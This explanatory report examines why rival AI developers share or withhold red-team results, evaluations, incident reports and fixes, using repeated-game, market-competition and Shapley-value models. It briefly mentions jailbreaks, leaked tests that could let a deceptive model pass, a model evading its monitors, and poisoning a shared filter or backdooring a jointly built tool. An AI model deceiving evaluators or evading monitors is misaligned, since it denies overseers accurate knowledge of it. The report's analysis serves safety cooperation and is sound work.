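# Incentives for rival AI developers to share safety evaluations and incident data

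## What developers could share, and why they hold it back

AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI train advanced AI models, and each learns things about how such models fail. Their models are similar enough that an attack on one sometimes works on the others, and a test that exposes dangerous behaviour in one is worth running on all of them. Information sharing is the voluntary exchange of such findings among developers, or between developers and government. But the developers also compete, so a company needs some reason to tell its rivals what it knows.

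In a 2026 study by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, after a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI. *AI Security Priorities*, the resulting paper, says that failures discovered by one organisation "often remain unknown to others until they recur". Several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to developers. The paper lists some of its recommendations as good for the firm's business, but a sharing body is not among them.

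### Four kinds of safety information

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its failures before others do. It produces a list of attacks that worked, such as a phrasing that gets past a model's refusals (a "jailbreak"). A rival could use that list to protect its own system with little work. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They point out that some flaws affect many developers' models, but they found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. An outside researcher's warning to one company therefore probably doesn't reach the others.

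Developers hold back red-team results partly because of misuse, since people can use a working attack until every affected model has a defence against it. The results can also reveal what a model can do. For example, a report that testers got a model to plan a step in making a pathogen shows that the model can plan that step. xAI writes in its safety framework that it may redact what it publishes "to protect public safety, national security, and our intellectual property", and that it may give unredacted versions to vetted outside red teams or government agencies, but it does not list other developers as recipients. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores xAI at 25% for sharing with peers and governments, and marks it down for hedging its commitments with "may".

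An evaluation suite is a set of scored tasks that measures what a model can do or tends to do. A rival that receives one saves the work of building it and may catch problems that its own tests miss. The risks to the owner are less obvious. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is about states, but most of the risks it lists also apply to companies. To find the worst a model can do, testers need techniques for drawing out its best performance, and those techniques also improve ordinary products. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions. A precise score for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a target to work toward.

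Another reason to hold back tests is that they can leak. If test questions end up in training data, a model can pass because it has already seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes this happening to a widely used coding test. Every leading model that the company examined could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement, and models that had seen the problems were more likely to solve them. Leaks matter more for safety tests than for coding tests, because a leaked test of whether a model deceives its users could let an unsafe model pass. Each additional recipient of a test suite makes a leak more likely. A developer can therefore have a good safety reason for keeping its best tests private, but outsiders cannot easily tell that reason from a commercial one.

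Incident reports are the third kind of information developers could share. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its intended limits; a near miss could have caused harm but did not. A rival that reads an honest account of either can look for the same weakness in its own system without first having the accident itself. But the developer that shares the account gives plaintiffs, regulators and journalists material they could use against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, says that as a result, developers have detailed logs of only their own systems' failures, while public databases cover many companies but rely on what has become public. It proposes that insurers pool the data, though it concedes that insurers have historically withheld data they thought gave them an edge in pricing.

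Better pooled data would also help people who estimate the risks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) count red-team exercises and observed incidents among the evidence that could update such estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their paper, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They argue that progress will depend in part on tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail.

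The last kind is the fix for a flaw, such as a filter, a change in training, or a monitor that halts a suspicious session. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the gains to recipients as faster adoption of techniques that work and less duplicated research. A fix is probably the kind most likely to also give its owner a product advantage. Bucknall and colleagues' example of a safety technique that also improved performance is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. A company that shares such a method gives rivals part of what it sells. A detailed description of a filter also helps attackers work out what the filter misses.

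Felstead adds that US antitrust law gives developers a reason to withhold all four kinds of information. The law limits what competitors may agree on and tell each other, and the possibility of an investigation may deter developers even from lawful exchanges. Anthropic asked for official guidance on this in a 2024 submission to the US government.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that are often confused. The Forum is an industry non-profit whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. In the paper's terms, information sharing is a continuous exchange of findings in several directions among participants, in anticipation of problems. Incident reporting is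 one-way. When a specific event meets set criteria, the company reports it to a public authority, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it while it is still going on.

Response raises fewer incentive problems than sharing or reporting, because a developer has strong reasons to contain its own emergency. Sharing and reporting can also interfere with each other. The Forum warns that if taking part in a sharing forum exposed members to new reporting duties, they would "rationally limit what they share". It therefore wants reportable incidents defined narrowly and most near misses left to voluntary channels. The Forum's members would carry the reporting duties, so they have an interest in limiting those duties, but its worry about sharing is still reasonable.

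### Why a useful finding stays private

A warning about a jailbreak is what economists call non-rival, meaning one developer can use it without leaving any less for the others. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) applies the term to language models, which can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost, although their owners can still shut people out. Safety findings have both properties. Once a developer has paid for the testing, sharing the result costs almost nothing, so society loses out when the finding stays inside one company. But the developer paid for the work, and much of the value of sharing it would go to competitors that did not.

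Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave an early account of the wider problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They asked why companies that would all prefer to build safe systems might fail to do so. If coming first in a technological race brings the largest reward, a company can improve its expected position by reducing its safety work to move faster. This worsens its rivals' expected positions and gives them a reason to reduce their safety work too. They may all end up in much the same positions as before, with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and the researchers accept that this may not be true of AI.

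They set the choice out as a game between two companies. Let *a* be what a company gets if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects, and *d* if both defect; let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. Cooperation is then the rational choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

A developer has more reason to cooperate when it has more trust in its rival (a higher *p*), more to gain from mutual cooperation (*a*), less to lose from cooperating if the rival defects (*b*), less to gain from defecting while the rival cooperates (*c*), or more to lose if both defect (*d*).

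Askell and colleagues applied their inequality to spending on safety, but it also fits the sharing of findings. If, to use invented numbers, a developer gains 5 from receiving a rival's findings and loses 2 by handing over its own, then *a* (both share) is 3, *b* (only it shares) is −2, *c* (only the rival shares) is 5 and *d* (neither shares) is 0. When the rival shares with probability *p*, sharing yields 5*p* − 2 and withholding yields 5*p*, so withholding is better by 2 whatever *p* is. Trust alone therefore does not help, at least in a single round. Cooperation gets easier when companies meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other for withholding.

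The estimated loss of 2 from sharing may also be too high, because a rival's accident can hurt the developer. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short version of the same argument, notes that one failure can damage public trust in a whole industry. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) offers some experimental support. In its study of 720 participants, a chatbot's immoral conduct lowered people's moral opinion of that chatbot and of chatbots in general. The study measured only attitudes, but if the effect carries over to customers and legislators, a developer whose warning prevents a rival's disaster recovers part of what it lost by giving the warning, perhaps all of it.

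### Three failures and three families of scheme

In the example, the 5 that a silent developer gets is the reward for free-riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. A developer free-rides if it uses its competitors' jailbreak warnings to patch its own models but never sends a warning back.

The other two failures look like sharing from outside, so they do not show up in a game where companies either share or don't. Strategic withholding means taking part in a scheme while keeping back the information most useful to rivals or most damaging to oneself. A developer might submit forty minor jailbreaks in a year and leave out the one that made its newest model help with a cyberattack. Poisoning means contributing false or harmful data that makes the shared result worse. If developers were training a common filter for dangerous requests, one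 could submit falsely labeled examples so that the filter learned to let certain requests through. Bucknall and colleagues raise a related danger among states, that one partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool for checking compliance and then fake its own compliance.

Three kinds of scheme try to change these payoffs. Credit by contribution rewards each participant, with money or access to something valuable, according to how much its contribution improved the shared result. In the example, any reward worth more than 2 makes sharing worthwhile. A reciprocity club gives its members information only as long as they supply it. This removes the free-rider's payoff of 5 and makes sharing the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.4, so trust starts to matter. A reporting mandate is a legal duty to report specified events or test results to an authority, with a penalty for failing to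 do so. It often needs a safe harbour, which legally protects those who report under set conditions. The mandate helps rivals only if the authority passes on what it learns.

Payment, membership clubs and mandates all require somebody to judge what a contribution is worth. Paid participants are tempted to inflate what they send, club members may share just enough to stay in, and a company under a mandate can interpret the definition of an incident narrowly.

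### Federated learning, and where the analogy stops

Much of the experimental work on these incentives comes from federated learning, a way for several parties to train one model without sharing their raw data. A central server sends every participant the current model. Each participant trains it a little further on its own records and sends back the changed model. The server averages these models, typically weighting each participant by its number of records, and sends out the result for another round. Hospitals could use this method to build a joint diagnostic model without exchanging patient files.

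Sharing safety findings resembles training a model jointly. In both cases, several parties, possibly competitors, each hold private information, and all of them would gain from the combined result. In joint training, any party can contribute noise and still receive the finished model, or contribute something designed to spoil it.

The differences between federated learning and incident sharing matter more than the similarities for judging which schemes would work. Records in federated learning are mostly alike, so the server can count them, and it can test whether the joint model improved after a given participant joined. Incident reports vary more in value. One report of a model evading its monitors may matter more than a thousand reports of rude answers, and its value to a rival depends on whether that rival was about to suffer the same failure, which may be unknown to both companies. An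 incident report is also useful only if someone else reads it, whereas a hospital can take part in federated learning without sharing its files. Finally, it is harder to reward participants in proportion to what they contribute. A server can give a poor contributor a weaker model, but a warning that arrives late or without its details may be no use.

Experiments in federated learning can show whether a reward rule withstands free-riders and saboteurs when contributions are easy to score, but they are much less useful when contributions are hard to score. Economic theory can show when sharing benefits a developer and whether a rule change would encourage or discourage it, but not how large the effects are among actual developers. Other industries provide decades of evidence on how competitors behave, but under regulators and accident rates that AI does not have, and seldom with a comparison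 group. Interviews can shed light on motives, though people may not be candid about their own employer. The conduct of AI developers and regulators up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence, but it covers the shortest period and underrepresents successful withholding, which leaves little trace.

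## Economic models of when competitors gain from sharing

Developers that share information for years can punish a rival that withholds it by ending the exchange. Whether that threat deters withholding depends on how long they expect the exchange to last and how easily they can notice withholding.

### Sharing as a repeated game

Suppose two developers exchange findings every quarter. The sender loses 2 by sharing, as in the earlier example, but the receiver gains 3 instead of 5. If both share, each has a net gain of 1 that quarter. A developer that withholds while its rival shares gains 3, and if both withhold, neither gains anything.

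A payoff next quarter is worth less to a developer than the same payoff now, partly because there may be no next quarter. One of the companies could close, or pull so far ahead that it no longer needs the other. The discount factor, *δ*, expresses this as a number between 0 and 1. If both developers keep sharing, each can expect 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *δ*). Now suppose that one act of withholding ends the exchange for good. The developer that withholds gets 3 this quarter and nothing afterwards, so sharing is at least as good when

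1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3, which means *δ* ≥ 2/3.

If developers discount the future only because the exchange might stop, a discount factor of 2/3 is a modest requirement, since it means they expect the exchange to last three quarters (nine months) on average.

The condition gets much stricter when withholding is hard to notice. Suppose the rival notices it only a quarter of the time. A developer that keeps withholding gets 3 now and has a three-in-four chance of being in the same position next quarter. Its expected total, *V*, is therefore 3 + ¾*δV*, so *V* = 3/(1 − ¾*δ*). Sharing is at least as good when

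1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3/(1 − ¾*δ*).

Multiplying out gives 1 − ¾*δ* ≥ 3 − 3*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 8/9. The developers now have to expect nine quarters of exchange instead of three.

If *s* is the cost that a developer saves each round by withholding, and *q* is the chance that its rival notices, the general condition in this example is *δ* ≥ *s*/(*s* + *q*). Strategic withholding is harder to stop than plain free-riding because the rival is less likely to notice it. Suppose one embarrassing finding accounts for 1.5 of the 2 units of cost, and a rival would have a 5% chance of noticing its absence. A developer that withholds only that finding saves 1.5 with *q* at 0.05, so *δ* has to be about 0.97. The developers would need to expect nearly eight years of quarterly exchanges.

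So a reciprocity club can enforce only what it can see, such as attendance or the number of reports. If it cannot see what members hold back, they will tend to share only findings that do them little harm to disclose. Better detection helps a good deal. In the original example, doubling the chance of noticing withholding from a quarter to a half lowers the required *δ* from 0.89 to 0.80. A club could improve detection by having outsiders test members' models for flaws that members should have reported.

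Two complications make sharing harder to sustain. First, some quarters bring a finding that is unusually damaging to share. If sharing it would lower a developer's payoff by 20, and the developer values the exchange at 1 per round, it will keep the finding unless *δ* is at least 20/21, even if its rival is certain to notice. Second, a developer that sends nothing may have found nothing, so its rival may wrongly accuse it of withholding. If such mistakes end an honest exchange 5% of the time, the required *δ* in the example with one-in-four detection rises from 0.89 to 0.95. If they end it one time in twelve or more, no amount of patience can sustain sharing.

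Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, studied the same problem among any number of companies that share information about security breaches. They argue that monitoring is always imperfect because other firms cannot verify what a firm privately knows about its own breaches. They prove that sufficiently patient firms can still sustain full disclosure if a central body publishes an imperfect rating of each firm's reports, or if the firms tell each other whom they suspect of holding back. Permanent silence is also a stable outcome, so the proofs show only that cooperation is possible, and a club needs something to get it started.

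In Naghizadeh and Liu's simplest example, each firm gains a fixed amount from every other firm that discloses and bears a fixed cost for disclosing. Sharing is then much easier to sustain in a larger group. With six members, a gain of 3 per sharing rival and a cost of 2, full sharing is worth 13 to each member, and a *δ* of only 0.38 is enough to sustain it if a firm that withholds has a one-in-four chance of being detected. But this assumes the cost doesn't rise with the number of rivals who read the report. If disclosure costs 2 per rival, the required *δ* goes back up to 8/9. Naghizadeh and Liu also consider findings that overlap, so that each additional member adds less than the one before.

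### Rivals that compete on price or quantity

The costs and gains so far are invented, but models of market competition derive them from how a rival's improvement changes a firm's profits. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) does this for firms that use data to train models. In its model, more data lowers a firm's cost per unit, with diminishing returns. The firms compete either by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition) or by setting prices (Bertrand competition, which is usually fiercer). A number *γ* measures how similar customers consider their products, from unrelated at 0 to almost the same near 1.

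Let *c*ᵢ be a firm's cost per unit without sharing, *c*ⱼ its rival's, and *c*ₛ the cost that both would have after pooling all their data. Under quantity competition the firm gains from pooling when

(2 − *γ*)(*c*ᵢ − *c*ₛ) > *γ*(*c*ⱼ − *c*ᵢ).

A firm gains from pooling data when its own saving outweighs the cost advantage it gives up, which matters more when the products are similar. A firm with less data than its rival has no advantage to give up, so it always wants to pool. A firm with more data agrees only if the rival contributes enough data.

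In an example with two firms, one has 100 data points and the other has 300, and the avoidable part of the cost is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of points. The larger firm agrees to pool only if *γ* is below 0.22, so the products have to be quite different. Under price competition the limit is slightly lower. If the task is harder to learn, with costs falling in proportion to 1/√*n*, additional data remain valuable for longer and the limit rises to 0.31. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved both tendencies for two firms and found the same pattern in simulations with three and four.

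They also let two quantity-setting firms bargain over how much to share. The smaller firm shares everything, while the larger one shares almost nothing when the gap between them is wide. In the example with 1/*n* costs and fairly similar products (*γ* = 0.8), by their formula, the larger firm gives about 14 of its 300 points for all 100 of its rival's.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, reached a more optimistic result about withholding. In their model, two price-setting firms decide whether to train a joint model and then how much data to contribute. If they agree to train together, both contribute all their data. Without a payment, the firm with more data joins only if competition is mild or the gap in data is small. A payment from the other firm can persuade it to join, but only at intermediate levels of competition.

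Meng and colleagues' result depends on each firm selling the jointly trained model, so a firm that withholds data makes its own product worse. But a developer that doesn't share a jailbreak it has found can still patch its own system. Developers in a club for sharing safety findings therefore have a stronger incentive to withhold than the firms in that economic model.

Tong and Manea (2026) show in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* that even equal rivals can lose by pooling data. They study products, such as robots, that improve as companies collect data from their use. Pooled data make both firms more productive, so both produce more and the price falls. When each firm's capacity is fixed, the firms gain from pooling only if total industry revenue rises. If the price is 10 minus total output, for example, raising output from 4 to 5 lifts revenue from 24 to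 25, but raising it from 6 to 7 cuts revenue from 24 to 21. Firms therefore have reason to keep pooling only when lower prices lead customers to buy much more. Tong and Manea conclude that blanket mandates to share data are misplaced. That conclusion may apply to logs of how AI agents perform in use, which can improve the product as well as its safety. It applies less to jailbreak warnings, which seldom let a rival serve more customers.

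### Competition on quality, and the equal-gain contract

Customers often choose an AI model for its quality more than its price. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, modelled competition of this kind. A firm with *n* data points has precision *P*(*n*), the probability that a customer who visits it accepts its offer. Its market share, the probability that a customer visits it in the first place, is

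*P*(*n*ᵢ)ʳ / (the sum of *P*(*n*ⱼ)ʳ over all the sharing firms + the pull of outside firms),

where *r* measures how sensitive customers are to differences in precision. Profit is market share times precision. Receiving data always improves a firm's precision, but its market share may shrink if its rivals improve more.

Suppose *P*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + 100), *r* = 1, there are no outside firms, and two firms hold 100 and 300 points. Their precisions are 0.50 and 0.75, so their market shares are 0.4 and 0.6 and their profits are 0.20 and 0.45. If they share everything, both have 400 points and a precision of 0.80, and they split the market evenly, earning 0.40 each. Sharing would raise total profit from 0.65 to 0.80, but the larger firm would lose 0.05, so it will refuse.

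Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose a contract that multiplies every firm's precision by the same factor. This leaves the firms' relative market shares unchanged and raises every firm's profit by the same percentage. The firm with the most data receives everything the others have, and the others receive only enough to raise their precision by the same factor. In the example, the larger firm's precision rises from 0.75 to 0.80, a factor of about 1.067, so the smaller firm's may rise only from 0.50 to 0.533.

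| | Smaller firm: precision | Smaller firm: profit | Larger firm: precision | Larger firm: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Full sharing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Equal-gain contract | 0.533 | 0.213 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Both firms gain about 6.7%, but the smaller firm gives 100 points and receives only 14, because it needs only about 114 to reach a precision of 0.533. The larger firm agrees to the contract because it preserves that firm's lead.

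The contract is also strategyproof, at least against underreporting, so no firm gains by declaring less data than it has. Suppose the smaller firm declares 50 of its 100 points. It still uses all 100 itself, but it receives fewer than 3 points in return, and its profit falls from 0.213 to 0.200. If the larger firm declares only 150 of its 300, it appears closer in size to its rival than it is. The rival then receives about 47 points instead of 14, and the larger firm's profit falls from 0.48 to 0.46. The general proof requires precision to be concave, meaning each additional data point helps less than the one before.

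Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on records from the travel site Expedia. They trained models to predict which type of hotel a customer would book, and measured how accuracy grew with the amount of data. They then divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms and calculated the firms' profits. The contract raised profits by between 8% and 68%, and raised them most when prediction was hard and the firms held similar amounts of data. The measured accuracy curves were not perfectly concave, so the proof did not strictly apply. But when the researchers searched for profitable lies, a single under-reporting firm gained at most 0.04%, and firms gained at most 1.4% when two under-reported at once. Because the competition was simulated, the test cannot show whether actual rivals would sign.

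Outside competitors can make sharing profitable for the larger firm. In the worked example, if other companies exert a pull of 1.5, about twice that of the larger firm, full sharing raises the larger firm's profit slightly, from 0.205 to 0.206, because the two firms together take customers from the outsiders. The leading member of a sharing club has more to gain when much of the competition comes from outside the club.

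### Whether shared findings replace a firm's own spending

Models of computer security are closer to AI safety, since the firms in them exchange knowledge of attacks and defences. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security, with a fraction of each firm's spending also protecting the other. In the simplest case, protection from the other firm's spending is a perfect substitute for protection from a firm's own. If each firm would spend 100 alone and half of its spending also protects the other, each cuts its spending to about 67, gets the equivalent of 33 from its partner, and is as secure as before.

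Under other assumptions about how the protection from shared information combines with the protection a firm buys itself, security can rise or fall. In one numerical example, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the probability of a breach rises from 0.00185 to 0.00194. The firm is still better off because its savings exceed the increase in its expected loss. An AI developer might likewise accept more risk to save money, running fewer of its own red-team exercises once it has its rivals' results. That would be bad for the public if most of the harm from a failure falls on people outside the company.

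All these results assume that something forces the firms to share. When each firm chooses how much to share, the only equilibrium in the model is for neither to share anything. This happens even though the model leaves out the usual reasons for secrecy, since sharing has no direct cost and a breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts its rival. Firms share nothing because a firm that shares more lets its partner spend less, which leaves the partner with less to share in return.

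Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved well. Each member then bears all the losses it causes by withholding information, and on average the charges and subsidies cancel out. The organiser would need to verify every loss and know how likely each member is to suffer a breach, which nobody can yet estimate with much confidence for an AI developer.

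Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, one firm's sharing and security spending encourage the other to share and spend more. The conclusions differ because customers in this model notice sharing. When a firm shares what it knows, customers trust its rival's product more, so the rival can raise its price. That eases the pressure on the sharing firm to keep its own price low. But the sharing firm also risks a leak that would drive away its customers, so it usually does best to share some information, but never all of it.

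Similar products make sharing more attractive in Gal-Or and Ghose's main model, whereas Tsoy and Konstantinov found that they make it less attractive. The results are compatible because sharing affects the rival differently in the two models. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, shared data lower the rival's costs, so the rival competes harder. In Gal-Or and Ghose's, sharing raises demand for the rival's product, so the rival charges more. Gal-Or and Ghose also show that the incentive to share weakens when shared information cuts the rival's cost on each sale. For AI developers, the incentive therefore depends largely on how a finding would help a rival. A developer will want to keep a cheaper way to filter dangerous requests to itself, because sharing it would lower a rival's running costs. It has more reason to share a warning that prevents a public failure, since that mainly protects customers'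 trust.

The optimistic result holds only if sharing increases customers' confidence. If news of shared vulnerabilities frightens customers instead, neither firm shares. The firms' incentive to share also comes partly from higher prices, but Gal-Or and Ghose still find that society is better off with sharing. They would let an industry body coordinate sharing and security spending, with legislation to stop its members from colluding on prices. They also find that firms share more when one commits first than when both decide at once, which suggests that a single developer could start an exchange by publishing its findings.

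### Accidents that hurt everyone

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety spending when one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of ordinary failures, such as bad advice or toxic replies. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take sales from the others. The developer may spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and collects only part of the value its safety work creates.

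Tsoy's results are relevant to rival developers sharing findings, though he does not model it. If business customers pay for safety, a developer has a reason to look for flaws and a reason not to tell its rivals about them. If a developer collects only part of the value of its safety work, it loses less by giving some of that work away. Either effect could be larger.

He excludes catastrophic risks, which change the calculation most. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, which models companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. In their model, a catastrophe harms every company, whichever one causes it, so Gordon and colleagues' assumption that a rival's failure does a company no harm no longer holds.

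Suppose that, in the repeated game, a rival's accident also lowers a developer's payoff by 200. A finding that reduces the chance of that accident by one percentage point is then worth 2 to the developer that shares it, which equals what the developer loses by sharing. If the finding reduces the chance by more than that, the developer gains by sharing it even with a rival that never shares anything in return. Developers may therefore share the findings that matter most for preventing a catastrophe without a club, provided that they recognise those findings and believe the danger is real.

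Racing may weaken the incentive to share. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the pressure to cut safety work that Askell and colleagues described grows with the number of competitors. Companies may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching the goal is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. A rival that receives a safety finding for free might spend the savings on moving faster, much as the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model cut their security budgets. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too. Sharing findings might help make such a commitment credible, though they do not test that.

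### Assumptions that fail for safety findings

In the data-sharing models, data points are interchangeable, which is reasonable for hotel bookings but not for safety findings. Without a meaningful count of findings, nobody can draw up the equal-gain contract or check whether a firm has kept to it. Schemes that give credit by Shapley value, a participant's average marginal contribution, are meant to measure usefulness instead of volume, but somebody still has to see a finding before valuing it.

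The assumption of concavity, that each additional finding adds less value than the last, is also doubtful. Two weaknesses may each be harmless alone but dangerous together, so the second finding can be worth more than the first. The proof that no one gains by under-reporting does not cover such cases, and the reassuring results on hotel data provide little evidence about them.

Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that firms know roughly what data their competitors hold. A taxi company can estimate how many trips a rival has recorded, but an AI developer cannot estimate how many undisclosed failures a rival has found, and asking would reveal something about its own failures. Firms that cannot judge what a rival has to offer may refuse exchanges that would benefit both.

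The contract between unequal firms also rations data. Giving a smaller company 14 points out of 300 is harmless when the points are hotel bookings, but if they were known attacks, the smaller developer's model would remain vulnerable to most of the other 286, and its users would bear much of the risk. Colin-Mourre and colleagues call a contract Pareto-optimal when no other contract would make one firm better off without making another worse off. This definition counts only the firms' profits, so a Pareto-optimal contract can leave the public exposed to failures that one of the firms already knows how to prevent.

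## Schemes that reward each participant by contribution

When developers pool their safety findings, some will have found the same failures, so a scheme that rewards contributions has to divide the credit. Counting every report would reward the same discovery twice. Rewarding only failures that nobody else reported would give nothing to two developers that independently found the same dangerous flaw. Most research on this problem starts from the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953.

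### How the Shapley value divides credit

Suppose developer A reports failures 1 to 4, B reports failures 3 to 5, and C reports only failure 5. The pool's value is the number of distinct failures in it, which is five. If the developers join one at a time and each gets credit for the failures not already in the pool, A's credit depends on when it joins. A adds four failures if it joins first, but only two if it joins after B. A developer's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible joining order.

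| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When value is a simple count, a shortcut is to split the credit for each failure equally among the developers that reported it. Developer A gets full credit for failures 1 and 2, and half for failures 3 and 4.

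The general formula works for any way of valuing a pool. If *n* participants take part and *v*(*S*) is the value of what a group *S* can supply, participant *i* gets

*φ*ᵢ = the sum, over every group *S* that excludes *i*, of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where |*S*| is the number of members in the group and 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The first is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

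The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms listed in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020). The credits add up to the value of the whole pool (efficiency). Participants that would add the same value to every group get the same credit (symmetry), and a participant that never adds any value gets none (the null-player axiom). Credits from two separate pools can be added together (linearity), so a club gets the same result whether it scores jailbreaks and incidents jointly or separately.

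### Copying and false identities

None of the axioms concerns where a finding came from. If C gets A's four findings and submits them with its own, the pool still holds the same five failures, but C's credit rises from 0.5 to 2.17, while A's falls from 3 to 1.67 and B's from 1.5 to 1.17.

A can also cheat without stealing anything. If it enters as two participants, each reporting failures 1 to 4, together they get 3.33 instead of 3. Ten identities would get 3.82, nearly all the credit for what A found. Han and colleagues prove that entering twice never lowers a participant's total if each contribution adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment with a model that classifies handwritten digits, in which one party's combined credit rose and the honest party's fell as the first party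 added copies of itself.

A developer can lose by entering the same finding under two identities if that finding is valuable only in combination with another developer's. For example, if A's and B's findings are worth 10 together and nothing apart, each developer gets 5. If A enters its finding twice, its two identities get only 3.33 in total.

One remedy for splitting is the Banzhaf value, which gives every possible group equal weight instead of averaging over joining orders. It produces the same credits of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 in the honest example. If A enters twice, its total stays at 3, and if it enters three times, its total drops to 2.25. But the credits may no longer add up to the value of the pool, which is awkward if the reward is a fixed sum. C can also still raise its credit to 2 by copying A.

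AI developers are few and well known, so copying is probably the greater danger for them. A club could collect findings under seal and give credit only to the first developer to report each one. That would stop C from profiting by what it learned from the pool. But it would also encourage developers to file half-checked reports in order to be first. Independent confirmation, which is useful when a failure is hard to reproduce, would earn no credit.

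Shapley credit has the opposite fault of rewarding work the group didn't need. Without C the pool would still hold all five failures, yet C gets 0.5. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, prove a general version of this for federated learning. If participants receive their Shapley shares in money, and none is at the limit of what it can supply, at least one contributes more data than is best for the group. This happens because the Shapley average includes small groups, in which extra data are worth more than they are to the whole group. When participants hold different kinds of data, some may even do better by training alone. The paper's alternative is to reimburse each participant's costs and charge it for the benefit it receives. This gets the total contribution right and, provided nobody's data harm anyone else, keeps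 everyone willing to join. But some participants then receive less than their Shapley share, so a club has to choose between fairness in this sense and efficiency.

### Computing the value, and deciding what a finding is worth

An exact calculation requires the value of every possible group of participants. Three participants form 8 groups (counting the empty one), ten form 1,024, and thirty form more than a billion. In federated learning, each group needs its own training run, and *TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation required as prohibitive. Researchers therefore use approximations, which now need little computation. The method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) estimates credit during a single training run, and its most efficient version adds almost no extra time.

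For AI developers the arithmetic is a minor problem, since the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would form only 64 groups. Valuing each group's findings is much harder. If failure 5 lets a model help with a cyberattack, and the scorer counts it as ten ordinary failures, the credits for A, B and C change from 3, 1.5 and 0.5 to 3, 6 and 5. C moves from last place to well ahead of A without any new findings.

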